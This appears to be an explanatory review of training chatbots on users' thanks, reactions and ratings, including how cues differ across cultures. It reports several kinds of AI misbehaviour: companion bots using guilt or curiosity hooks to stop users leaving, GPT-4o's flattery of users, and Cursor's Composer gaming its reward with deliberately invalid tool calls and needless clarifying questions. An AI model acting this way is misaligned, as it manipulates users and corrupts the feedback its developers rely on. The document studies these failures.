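| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37.4%. Including Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, it is about 31%.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies at random and could leave or stay. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated, on a scale up to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral reply was slightly different in that study.

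| The chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Further messages from the user | Further seconds in the chat | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says it wants to tell the user one more thing | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
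| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. Hinting that the chatbot had something more to say drew about 15 times as many messages. It didn't make people more likely to want to quit the app, so a developer who watched for lost customers would probably miss it.

The researchers attribute the extra messages mainly to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. They also read 250 conversations in which the user had kept writing, and in about 75% of these the user repeated that they wanted to leave. About 43% of the users responded politely. One comforted a pleading chatbot with "You have been more than enough". Software that detects gratitude could easily classify that as praise and reward the plea that prompted it.

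The study doesn't show that training caused this behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues say it could come from optimisation, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning. A chatbot could also have picked up clinginess from romantic fiction in its original training data. The ranking of the apps gives little support to a simple link between training on engagement and these tactics. Chai's developers have published research on training chatbots for engagement, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that used the tactics. The other companies may also train for engagement without saying so. A company could test whether training is the cause by sending its model the same goodbyes before and after each stage of training, with the developer's instructions unchanged.

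## What happened when companies trained products on users' approval?

Companies that trained products on their users' approval have mostly got more of it. Meta, OpenAI and the coding company Cursor also found that their models picked up unwanted habits, such as needless goodbyes and deliberately broken commands. Unlike the experiments with simulated users, these cases involve real people using real products. But most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which choose what to measure and publish.

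### Chai's chatbots kept people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company used its users' behaviour to choose replies. They trained small reward models to predict whether the user would keep talking after a reply, press the button for a different reply, or give a high star rating. The chatbot stayed the same. It generated four replies to each message, and the app showed the one with the highest score.

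In a 30-day A/B test, the researchers compared three reward models with the plain chatbot.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A developer who had judged the three reward models by conversation length would have chosen the first, which had the worst retention, the share of users who keep using a product. The gap between the second and third models is within the margin of error, about 4.5 points either way for each.

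Star ratings were less useful. Chai asks for them on 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were four stars, the maximum, so most of the information was in the lower ratings. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get four stars made almost no difference to conversation length (+1.2%, give or take 2.5), but one that predicted whether it would get at least three raised it by 9.8%.

Conversation length also depends on things other than the reply. When Chai deliberately slowed its chatbot by one second, conversations became 3% shorter. Irvine and colleagues tracked only how people used the app, so their results don't show whether using it more benefited anyone. Their paper is an unfinished draft with "X%" in place of one result. Choosing the best of four replies is also an even milder form of optimization than choosing the best of 20, as Pang and colleagues did with BlenderBot. Meta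 went further and trained the chatbot itself.

### Meta trained a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues chose heart reactions as their reward after comparing them with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and linked to retention, which they defined as a new user still being active 8 to 14 days after the first day. When the share of hearts among a user's first-day reactions to replies was ten percentage points higher, the odds of that user staying were 8% higher. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in the share of thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

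These effects are small. If 20% of users normally stay, 8% higher odds raise that to 21.3%. Ten percentage points is also a hundred times the average rate of hearts, which was about one per thousand replies. The analysis accounted for how much people used the chatbot on their first day, but someone who liked it from the start might both give more hearts and come back, whatever the quality of individual replies.

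The reward model was good at predicting hearts. It scored a reply that had earned a heart above one that hadn't 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot also had a 0.95 correlation with the changes in heart rates when Meta tested those versions on users. Meta had not trained any of the ten to earn hearts, so this shows that the score was a good measure before it was used as a training target. The researchers also found that the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and concluded that it would probably help only with tone and style.

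A separate experiment tested whether a reward model needs to see two replies to the same request. It used a public dataset of paired replies, discarding one reply from each pair at random and labelling the rest good or bad. A reward model trained on these single replies was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two than one trained on the pairs. This is encouraging for training on reactions to single replies. But annotators had judged every reply in the dataset, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when users choose when to react.

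Meta then trained three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot with 70 billion parameters. The training for all three put a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward, based on annotators' preferences, and 0.3 on a safety reward, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
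| Hearts per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals on a separate test | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and 28% with the higher one. Because hearts are rare, the 28% gain amounts to about 280 more per million replies. The 9.7% gain is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1% to 19%.

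Han and colleagues report the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Those percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural zero, so the differences between scores are more informative. Under the formula that developers fit to annotators' comparisons, annotators would prefer the original chatbot's reply about 56% of the time for a gap of 0.25 points and about 52% for a gap of 0.07, which makes the loss real but modest. The paper's introduction describes up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", although the version that gained 28% was also the least helpful.

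The reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because users rarely reacted to refusals with a heart. Filtering the training data for safety made little difference, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to correct the bias. This didn't fully work, since the share of unsafe replies rose in both versions.

### Why hearts led to goodbyes

People often used a heart to end a conversation warmly. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one. The reward model learned to associate goodbyes with hearts, and the chatbot then learned to say goodbye whether or not the user was leaving, an example of the causal kind of Goodhart's law. In one case, a user returned with a greeting, and the high-scoring reply was "It was nice chatting with you". In another, a user typed gibberish several times and got a goodbye each time.

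The same training roughly halved follow-up questions, such as offers of more help at the end of a reply. Some of those questions were probably filler. But a chatbot that asks fewer questions would also be less likely to ask the tenant what the lease says, and that omission is much harder to spot in a log than a stray "bye".

Goodbyes explain only a small part of the extra hearts. The share of replies with "bye" rose by about two percentage points under the higher weight. If each of those replies was twice as likely as average to earn a heart, they would have raised the total by about 2%, far less than the 28% increase. Most of the gain probably came from a more cheerful tone, since hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Banning the word "bye" would therefore leave nearly all of the change in place.

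### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised them too much. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". This example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to OpenAI, the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

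The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change was an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Memory also made the flattery worse in some cases.

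An invented example shows how an extra reward can change which answer training favours. Suppose honest criticism of a business plan scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up ratings, while praise scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up score is given a weight of 0.3 and added to the main reward, criticism totals 0.95 and praise totals 0.87. With a weight of 0.6, criticism totals 1.10 and praise totals 1.14, so training favours praise even though criticism still scores higher on the main reward.

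The accounts differ on how much the ratings mattered. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account a few days later described user feedback as one of several contributors. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. None of these accounts describes a version with all the other changes but without the extra reward, so they don't show how much of the flattery the reward caused.

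Some of ChatGPT's flattery predated the April update. When OpenAI withdrew that update, it went back to a version from late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included the March version. OpenAI kept that version because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Some of the troubling conversations began before the April update, so the extra reward can't account for all of them.

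### Why the tests passed it

OpenAI tested the update in three main ways before release. Its automated tests covered subjects such as maths, coding and chat, and the results looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Expert testers tried the model by hand, and some said it felt slightly off. Then a small share of users tried it in an A/B test. They preferred its replies and were more likely to return each day, according to four employees who spoke to the newspaper.

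The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that the model was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. OpenAI released it anyway because of the A/B test, and later called the decision a mistake.

The A/B test was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the reward. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between replies, and how much people use the product. If training on thumbs ratings makes a chatbot more flattering, and people like flattery, the flattering version will do well on all three. Meta's measure, the rate of heart reactions, has the same weakness. A rise in hearts shows that the training worked as designed, but not that the chatbot became more useful.

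Users outside the test exposed the problem within two days. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a withdrawal of the update that took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some users try new models early, and treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the A/B results were good.

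OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may be harder than it sounds, because the flattering version had also done well at bringing users back each day. People can return to a chatbot every day because it flatters them. A better but slower test would be to ask them a month later whether they regretted acting on its advice.

The pressure to please users continued after the rollback. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and, according to outside experts, safer. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

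### Role-play apps turned back to paid judges

Two developers of role-play chatbots now rely less on users' reactions in training. *CharacterFlywheel* covers 15 versions of the model behind Meta's characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies. Meta also trained models to predict five user cues, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user would write again within ten minutes. It used only two of them, thumbs-up and writing again, and only to help select replies for the chatbot to imitate.

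Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. The gains reached 8.8% for how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% for how much they used them when they did. These results show that a company can raise engagement without using users' reactions as its main reward. They don't show that the characters helped anyone, since the aim was engagement.

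Paid judges didn't prevent over-optimization in version 12, the exception among the eight. On users' conversations, Meta's reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, far more than usual. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. People used the characters 2.9% less, and the model also used many more emoji. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that training has gone too far.

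MiniMax, the company behind the role-play app Talkie, reached a similar position after training directly on users' reactions. Its *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* reports that models trained on raw counts of turns, session times or likes tended either to drift towards extreme material, such as controversial or "clickbait" replies, or to become bland and repetitive. The company gives no figures for either problem. It now has annotators use the app as if they were customers, filters their reactions before training on them, and stops training when the replies start to lose variety.

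MiniMax found that, in existing logs, session length predicted satisfaction well and the number of turns less well. Session length would still be a risky reward, because an app can also lengthen sessions by resisting users' goodbyes, as Talkie and other companion apps do.

### Suggestions that programmers accept

Coding tools are a better setting for learning from users because programmers have a practical reason to reject bad output. Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab that suggests the next change as someone types. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it.

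Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing a suggestion raised the model's expected reward only if the chance of acceptance was above 25%. Cursor retrained the model on new user reactions about every two hours. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before with a fifth fewer interruptions. This is a clear improvement for users, and more convincing than a rise in heart reactions.

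A reward based only on acceptance can still favor trivial help. Suppose a programmer would accept a closing bracket 60% of the time and a useful twenty-line function 20% of the time. Under the simplified reward, suggesting the bracket would earn 0.35 on average and suggesting the function −0.05, so the model would learn to offer brackets and withhold functions. Cursor's actual reward takes the size of a suggestion into account.

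GitHub ran into this problem with Copilot, a competing tool. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It began to optimize for how many of the accepted characters stayed in the code as well. A later model increased the number of retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

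Some bad habits in these products come from rewards other than users' approval. An early version of the new Copilot model padded code with comments during training, when it was rewarded for the quality, relevance and helpfulness of its code. OpenAI traced its models' frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. Any reward that slightly favours a habit can spread it, so Meta might have ended up with a different verbal tic if it had trained only on annotators' preferences.

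### Cursor's agent learned to avoid being judged

Cursor's Composer handles larger jobs than Tab, reading files, running commands and editing code in response to written requests. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a system from March 2026 that could release a retrained version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from people's use of the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the model, and checks it on a set of coding tests before release. Because the cycle is short, users are reacting to the version being trained or one very close to it, which reduces the risk of training on reactions to an outdated version.

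In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Replies also arrived 10.3% faster. The extra speed could explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages, since a one-second delay shortened Chai's conversations.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid low rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Suppose an agent receives +1 for success and −1 for failure, and succeeds at a hard task one time in five. A real attempt averages −0.6, whereas an invalid call receives no penalty because the example is discarded. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

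This is a worse version of the missing-data problem, because the policy could influence which of its own failures were recorded. When a user simply leaves without giving feedback, the quality of the reply goes unrecorded by accident.

The second habit was asking questions to put off risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. A clarifying question is often the right response to a vague request, but the reward kept favouring questions even when Composer should have started work. Jackson and colleagues say the rate of edits would have fallen steeply if they had left this alone. They noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward, but they don't explain how.

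Meta's training halved the number of questions its chatbot asked, because people seldom put hearts on replies that ended with a question. Composer, by contrast, asked too many because questions carried no penalty. Neither reward depended on whether a question was necessary.

Composer's problem also shows why a reward that works in one product can fail in another. Tab's example reward gives 0 for making no suggestion, which is sensible because the programmer just carries on typing. But an unnecessary question from Composer wastes the time of someone who asked for an edit.

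### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more ways to cheat, because every step from collecting data to calculating the reward could have a weakness. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulation, where it earns the model a higher score. Real users want their work done and will object if it isn't, so each attempt to cheat becomes "a bug report" that helps developers repair the reward.

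The comparison with simulations has some support, because simulated training can also lead to reward hacking. Cursor trained a later model, Composer 2.5, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, used automated tests to supply the reward, and reports that this led to unexpected reward hacking.

Cursor's own two examples are weaker support for the idea that users' reactions expose cheating. If they had done so reliably, the broken tool calls and needless questions would have earned low rewards, and training would have removed them on its own. Instead, both became more common until Cursor fixed the reward. Engineers noticed at least the problem with the questions by tracking how often Composer edited code, which was not part of the reward.

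The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, a condition that Jackson and colleagues state themselves. When it does, a higher reward means a better product almost by definition. The difficult cases arise when users are pleased with something that isn't good for them, or can't see what is wrong. The people in OpenAI's A/B test liked the flattering model. A programmer may keep an edit with a security flaw for months, and it will count as a success under Cursor's reward.

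OpenAI's users exposed the flattery quickly, which supports Cursor's argument. But they did so by complaining in public after the release, whereas the thumbs ratings and the A/B test had both been favourable. Real users can be good at catching a model that cheats, provided the developer also listens to those whose reactions are not part of the reward.

Programmers are probably better able than most users to catch it. Composer gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects its agents to take on longer jobs and hear from people only every few hours, which would make feedback rarer but let users judge finished work.

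## Do the cues mean the same from different users and in different cultures?

The meaning of thanks depends much more on the user than the meaning of a kept edit does. A programmer who keeps an agent's edit probably wants it, whatever language they speak, but people differ in how often they thank, whom they thank and what words they use. Most research on differences in thanking concerns people talking to each other, so applying it to chatbots takes some guesswork.

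### Thanks in eight languages

Floyd, Rossi and colleagues (2018), in *Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude*, measured how often people thank each other in everyday life. They left cameras running unattended in homes and communities on five continents and recorded informal talk in eight languages, including English, Italian, Russian and Lao. They identified 1,597 requests, such as asking someone to pass the salt, with about 200 in each language.

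In 928 cases, people immediately did what someone asked. The person who had asked showed appreciation in 51 of those cases (5.5%), by saying something like "thank you" or "sweet", or just by nodding. English speakers, recorded in the United Kingdom, showed appreciation most often, in 18 of 124 cases (14.5%), and Italian speakers did so at a similar rate. Speakers of Cha'palaa, a language of Ecuador, never did so in 96 cases. Cha'palaa has no conventional way to say "thank you", and speakers who know the Spanish word "gracias" can't translate it into Cha'palaa.

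People were no less helpful where thanks were rare, and in every language they granted far more requests than they refused. A developer who judged these communities by how often people said thanks would wrongly conclude that English speakers got the best help, when mainly they were the most likely to express thanks for it.

The study covers family, friends and neighbours, and Floyd and colleagues note that thanks seem to be more common in shops and between strangers. A chatbot resembles a shop assistant in some ways and a household tool in others, so these percentages don't predict how often its users will thank it. Floyd and colleagues suggest that people don't thank someone for doing what they already expect of them, and this explanation may apply to chatbots better than the percentages do. If users think of answering questions as the chatbot's job, they may see no more reason to thank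 it than to thank a relative for passing the salt.

### Where thanks are unwelcome

In some cultures, thanking someone close to you can cause offence. According to The Conversation's *What Americans can learn from other cultures about the language of gratitude*, many people in South and Southeast Asia consider it inappropriate for close friends, or parents and children, to thank each other, because it makes the relationship more formal. They keep thanks for help that goes well beyond what the relationship requires. Newman, in *How cultural differences shape your gratitude*, describes an Asian-American student whose parents felt insulted by a letter of thanks, because it seemed to imply that their child hadn't expected them to be so generous.

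The anthropologist Arjun Appadurai offered an explanation in a 1985 essay on South India, quoted in the blog post *நன்றிகெட்ட நாயே* ("ungrateful dog", 2019). He argued that etiquette and morality are separate in the modern West, where thanking someone is often just good manners, but closely linked in Tamil society, which rests on people returning what they receive. In that society, words are a poor substitute for returning the favour. The blogger adds that Tamil has a vivid insult for the ungrateful but no easy way to say "thanks", so speakers often use the English word.

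None of this research involved chatbots. If the same customs apply to them, a user who shows gratitude by returning favours rather than saying thanks has no way to show it to a chatbot, which needs no favours. Thanks could also become rarer as a user grows attached to a companion app, because the app starts to feel like a friend. The developer would then get fewer thanks from some of the app's happiest users.

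### When an apology means thanks

The Japanese word "sumimasen" usually translates as "sorry", but people also use it to thank someone. Ide (1998), in *Sorry for your kindness*, observed people in public places in Japan and distinguished seven uses of the word. In one example, a clinic receptionist who was short of change said "sumimasen" while a patient looked for the right coins. She was both grateful and sorry to trouble him.

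Diegoli (2022), in *Sorry for your consideration*, explains the use of "sumimasen" for thanks through indebtedness. The word literally means "it is not finished", and someone who has received a favour uses it to acknowledge the burden on the other person and the debt that remains. Not all Japanese speakers approve of this use. Diegoli quotes a user of a question-and-answer site who thought people should say "arigatō" (thank you) instead, because "sumimasen" sounded as if they might complain later.

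Software can easily misread a word that expresses both thanks and apology. *SLUE Phase-2* (2022), a set of tests for programs that interpret speech, labels apologies and thanks separately, so such a word fits neither label well. *Conversational Analysis of Daily Dialog Data using Polite Emotional Dialogue Acts* (2022) notes that thanks tend to occur with joy and apologies with sadness. A classifier that learned this pattern could mark a grateful Japanese user as unhappy.

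Counting every "sumimasen" as thanks would be a worse mistake. In 100 random examples of the word from a large collection of Japanese web pages, Diegoli found only three that expressed something like thanks. The word usually means thanks when it follows a verb form that marks a favour received, as in "sumimasen for coming all this way". Unlike a list of keywords, a language model that reads the whole sentence could use this grammatical clue.

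The problem may also be smaller with chatbots than with people. Diegoli cites an earlier observation that a shop assistant thanks a customer with "arigatō" and not "sumimasen", because buying something doesn't burden the customer. Users who believe that a chatbot can't be inconvenienced may thank it with "arigatō" too.

Even between Japanese speakers, an apology does not fully substitute for thanks. Imai (2023), in *Why do we feel close to a person who expresses gratitude?*, asked 671 Japanese students to give feedback on an imaginary friend's application to study abroad. The friend's reply contained thanks, an apology for the trouble, both or neither. Students felt closer to the friend after thanks, with or without an apology, than after an apology alone or a reply with neither. But all four replies then asked for a second favour, which may have made the apology sound like part of the new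 request.

Other expressions can be positive or negative, depending on the situation. Cognition and Culture's *No “Thank You!”* describes an Ethiopian blessing, "May God give you!", that people use both to thank someone for an unusual gift and to turn away a beggar.

### Complaints and ratings

Negative cues vary too. Valentine (1996), in *Politeness Models in Indian English*, recorded ordinary conversations in India and found that speakers soften disagreement with apologies, hedges and respectful forms of address. They also sometimes begin a reply with "no" when they agree. When one speaker said that wife abuse was common in rural families, another replied, "No, it's common. Very much common even in very literate families." Speakers also add "no?" to the end of a sentence to soften it.

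A keyword rule that treats "no" as a sign of dissatisfaction would misread such messages and miss politely worded complaints. Valentine gives examples but no counts, so her work doesn't show whether Indian users complain less often than others. It does show that software can misread complaints even when everyone is writing in English.

People also use rating scales differently. Some choose the ends of a scale and others stay near the middle, a tendency survey researchers call response style, which varies between countries as well as individuals. If one user gives five stars to any reply that works, while another gives four and saves five for something exceptional, a developer who counts only five-star replies as successes will learn little from the second user beyond what an exceptional reply looks like. Lowering the threshold to four would include that user's ordinary successes, but it would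 also include mediocre replies that a more generous user rated four.

### What is known about users of machines

In *Coimagining the Future of Voice Assistants with Cultural Sensitivity*, Seaborn, Sawa and Watanabe (2024) asked 64 Americans and 71 Japanese people to write conversations with an ideal voice assistant about the weather, the news and a personal problem. Polite conventions such as "please", "thanks" and greetings appeared in 28% of the American conversations and 7% of the Japanese ones. In the Japanese conversations, most of these conventions were neutral phrases such as "I see".

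Most of the Japanese participants also used plain language for themselves and formal language for the assistant. If they talk to real assistants this way, a blunt message from them doesn't show how satisfied they are.

Culture probably doesn't explain all of the difference between 28% and 7%. Age or gender could account for some of it, since about 42% of the Americans were under 35, compared with 7% of the Japanese participants, and 41% of the Americans were men, compared with 62% of the Japanese participants. The participants also invented both sides of the conversation, and the count includes polite phrases they wrote for the assistant. People may be more polite in an imagined conversation than when they want a quick weather forecast.

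Logs of real conversations would be better evidence, but two of the main studies of feedback in chat logs looked closely only at English. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left other languages out of their hand count, so nobody knows how accurately their software finds thanks or complaints in, say, Japanese. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* also limited its real conversations to English, because human annotators had to check them. Both choices are reasonable, but they leave very little evidence about how people in different cultures thank chatbots.

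The public WildChat collection records the country each conversation came from and includes many languages. Researchers could use it to compare follow-up messages across countries, provided that native speakers labelled the messages and judged the quality of the chatbot's replies. Without the quality judgments, a low rate of thanks in one language might only mean that the chatbot was worse at that language.

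People within one culture also vary widely. Nearly a fifth of the feedback Cobot received in LambdaMOO came from one user. In interviews for *Exploring domains and ways of expressing gratitude in older couples*, every participant felt grateful for something about their partner, but only a third mentioned saying "thank you". Many of the others showed their gratitude through affection or small kindnesses. Even one person's habits can change with the listener. Newman describes a study in which Iranian students acknowledged favours differently depending on the favour and whether the helper had higher status.

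Expertise probably matters as well, because users can only correct mistakes that they notice. A lawyer's "thanks" for an answer about notice periods is much better evidence that the answer was correct than a tenant's, but a chat log rarely shows which of them wrote it.

### How one group can set the style for everyone

Users who thank a chatbot more often have more influence over its training. Suppose a chatbot helps 1,000 users in each of two groups, and 10% of the first group thank it but only 2% of the second do. The first group then supplies 100 positive examples and the second supplies 20, so a chatbot trained to imitate the thanked replies would get five-sixths of its examples from the first group.

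This does little harm if both groups like the same replies, but they may not. In the study by Seaborn and colleagues, Americans more often had the assistant ask questions, while Japanese participants more often had it work out what the user needed without being asked (16% of conversations, compared with 5%). In one Japanese example, a parent mentions a child's sports day and hopes for sun, and the assistant gives the forecast.

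Suppose a developer is choosing between a chatty style and a brief one, and tests both on each of two groups of 1,000 users. In this invented example, users who were helped say thanks 10% of the time in the first group and 2% of the time in the second, and users who weren't helped never do.

| | First group | Second group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users helped by chatty replies | 900 | 600 | 1,500 |
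| Thanks for chatty replies | 90 | 12 | 102 |
| Users helped by brief replies | 700 | 900 | 1,600 |
| Thanks for brief replies | 70 | 18 | 88 |

The brief style helps 100 more people, but the chatty style gets more thanks, so training on thanks would produce the chatty one. The people the brief style suited would lose it because they don't often say thank you.

### Why subtracting each user's average is not enough

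Subtracting each user's average rate of thanks corrects for differences in how often users say thanks. A reply then gets credit only for drawing more thanks than the user normally gives. If frequent thankers mostly ask for recipes and everyone else mostly asks for code, raw thanks will make the recipes look better than the code, and the subtraction removes that advantage.

Subtracting each group's average doesn't give the two groups equal influence, however. In the example above, the first group's average over both styles is 8%, so chatty replies score one percentage point above average and brief ones a point below. The second group's average is 1.5%, and its preference for brief replies moves the scores by only 0.3 points either way, so chatty replies still win. Dividing each group's thanks by its average instead would put brief replies ahead in this example, by about 2.08 to 1.93. To recover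 the number of people each style helped, the developer would have to divide by the share of helped users who give thanks, which is 10% in the first group and 2% in the second. Finding those shares means checking who was actually helped.

The averages are also hard to measure. A user who thanks the chatbot for 2% of its replies has about a two-thirds chance of never thanking it in 20 replies. A low average may also be the result of poor service. If the chatbot writes poor Tamil, Tamil-speaking users will thank it less, and subtracting their average will treat that poor service as normal.

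Subtracting a user's average score does not correct a misread cue, even if the average is measured perfectly. Suppose a classifier scores every "sumimasen" as −1 and everything else as 0, and a user says it as thanks after the best tenth of the replies. The user's average is −0.1, so after the subtraction the best replies score −0.9 and the rest score +0.1. Training would still discourage the replies that the user liked most.

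### Learning what each user's signals mean

Interaction-grounded learning tries to work out what a signal means from when it occurs. The earliest version assumed that a signal meant the same thing in every context. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lets the meaning of a signal depend on the user and extends the method to conversations with several steps.

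The system begins by trying different actions at random. It then learns to guess, from the user's reaction, which action it had taken. Suppose it has $K$ possible styles of reply, and style $a$ satisfies this user with probability $f(a)$. If a reaction means that the user was satisfied, the chance that the system had used style $a$ is

$$P(a \mid \text{satisfied}) = \frac{f(a)}{\sum_{a'} f(a')}$$

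and if it means that the user was dissatisfied, the chance is

$$P(a \mid \text{dissatisfied}) = \frac{1-f(a)}{K-\sum_{a'} f(a')}$$

Take ten styles, one of which satisfies the user 90% of the time, while each of the others does so 10% of the time.

| What the system has seen | Chance that it used the best style | Chance for each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| No reaction yet | 10% | 10% |
| A reaction that means "satisfied" | 50% | 5.6% |
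| A reaction that means "dissatisfied" | 1.2% | 11% |

Satisfaction is strong evidence for one style, while dissatisfaction doesn't favor any particular style. So if a user's "sumimasen" makes one style far more likely, the system can infer, without a dictionary or an annotator's label, that this user says it when pleased. If another user's "sumimasen" doesn't make any style much more likely, the system would treat it as a complaint.

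Zhang and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best possible policy, but slowly. Over $T$ conversations, the total satisfaction lost compared with using that policy from the start grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. The average loss per conversation therefore shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many conversations. They tested the method on an artificial problem and on data about users' bookings, and neither test shows how well it would interpret thanks in a chat.

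The proof also depends on assumptions that ordinary chat can break:

- **The reaction reveals whether the user was satisfied.** For a given user and situation, each signal must always mean the same thing. Someone who types "thanks" after good and bad replies alike breaks this rule, as does someone who never reacts.
- **The reaction depends on satisfaction and not on how the agent achieved it.** A closing line such as "Glad I could help!" breaks this rule if it prompts a polite "thanks" from someone who is no more satisfied than before.
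- **Satisfaction depends on the end of the conversation.** The method assumes a single hidden reward at the last step. In the tenant's conversation, the wrong notice period came at the beginning.
- **Most actions fail.** On average, a randomly chosen action must satisfy the user less than half the time, unless all actions do equally well and the designer already knows how well that is.

The last assumption is likely to be false for good chatbots, because most of their replies are at least acceptable. Suppose eight of the ten styles satisfy the user 90% of the time and the other two do so 10% of the time. A satisfied reaction now raises the chance that the reply was in any particular good style only from 10% to 12%, while a dissatisfied one raises the chance for each bad style from 10% to 35%. Because complaints now give stronger evidence of particular styles, a system built on the assumption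 that success is rare would mistake them for praise and learn to repeat the replies that caused them. The developer could avoid this by programming the system to assume that failures are rarer than successes, but would first have to know that this was true for each group of users.

Even a system that interpreted every user's cues correctly would learn only whether users were satisfied, which in the tenant's case is not the same as being helped.

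## What makes these cues safer to learn from?

Developers can correct for several of the faults in users' thanks and complaints, but each correction deals with one fault and may make another worse.

### Replies that users liked but didn't copy

Wang and colleagues designed ImplicitRM, a method for training reward models, to tell whether users disliked a reply or just had no reason to copy it. The method sorts replies into four groups.

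| Group | Did the user like the reply? | Would the user copy a reply they liked? | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | A copy |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No copy |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No copy |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No copy |

The log identifies only the first group. To estimate the rest, ImplicitRM trains two models together. One estimates $p$, the chance that the user likes the reply, and the other estimates $t$, the chance that the user would copy a reply they liked. The chance that a user liked a reply they didn't copy is then

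$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

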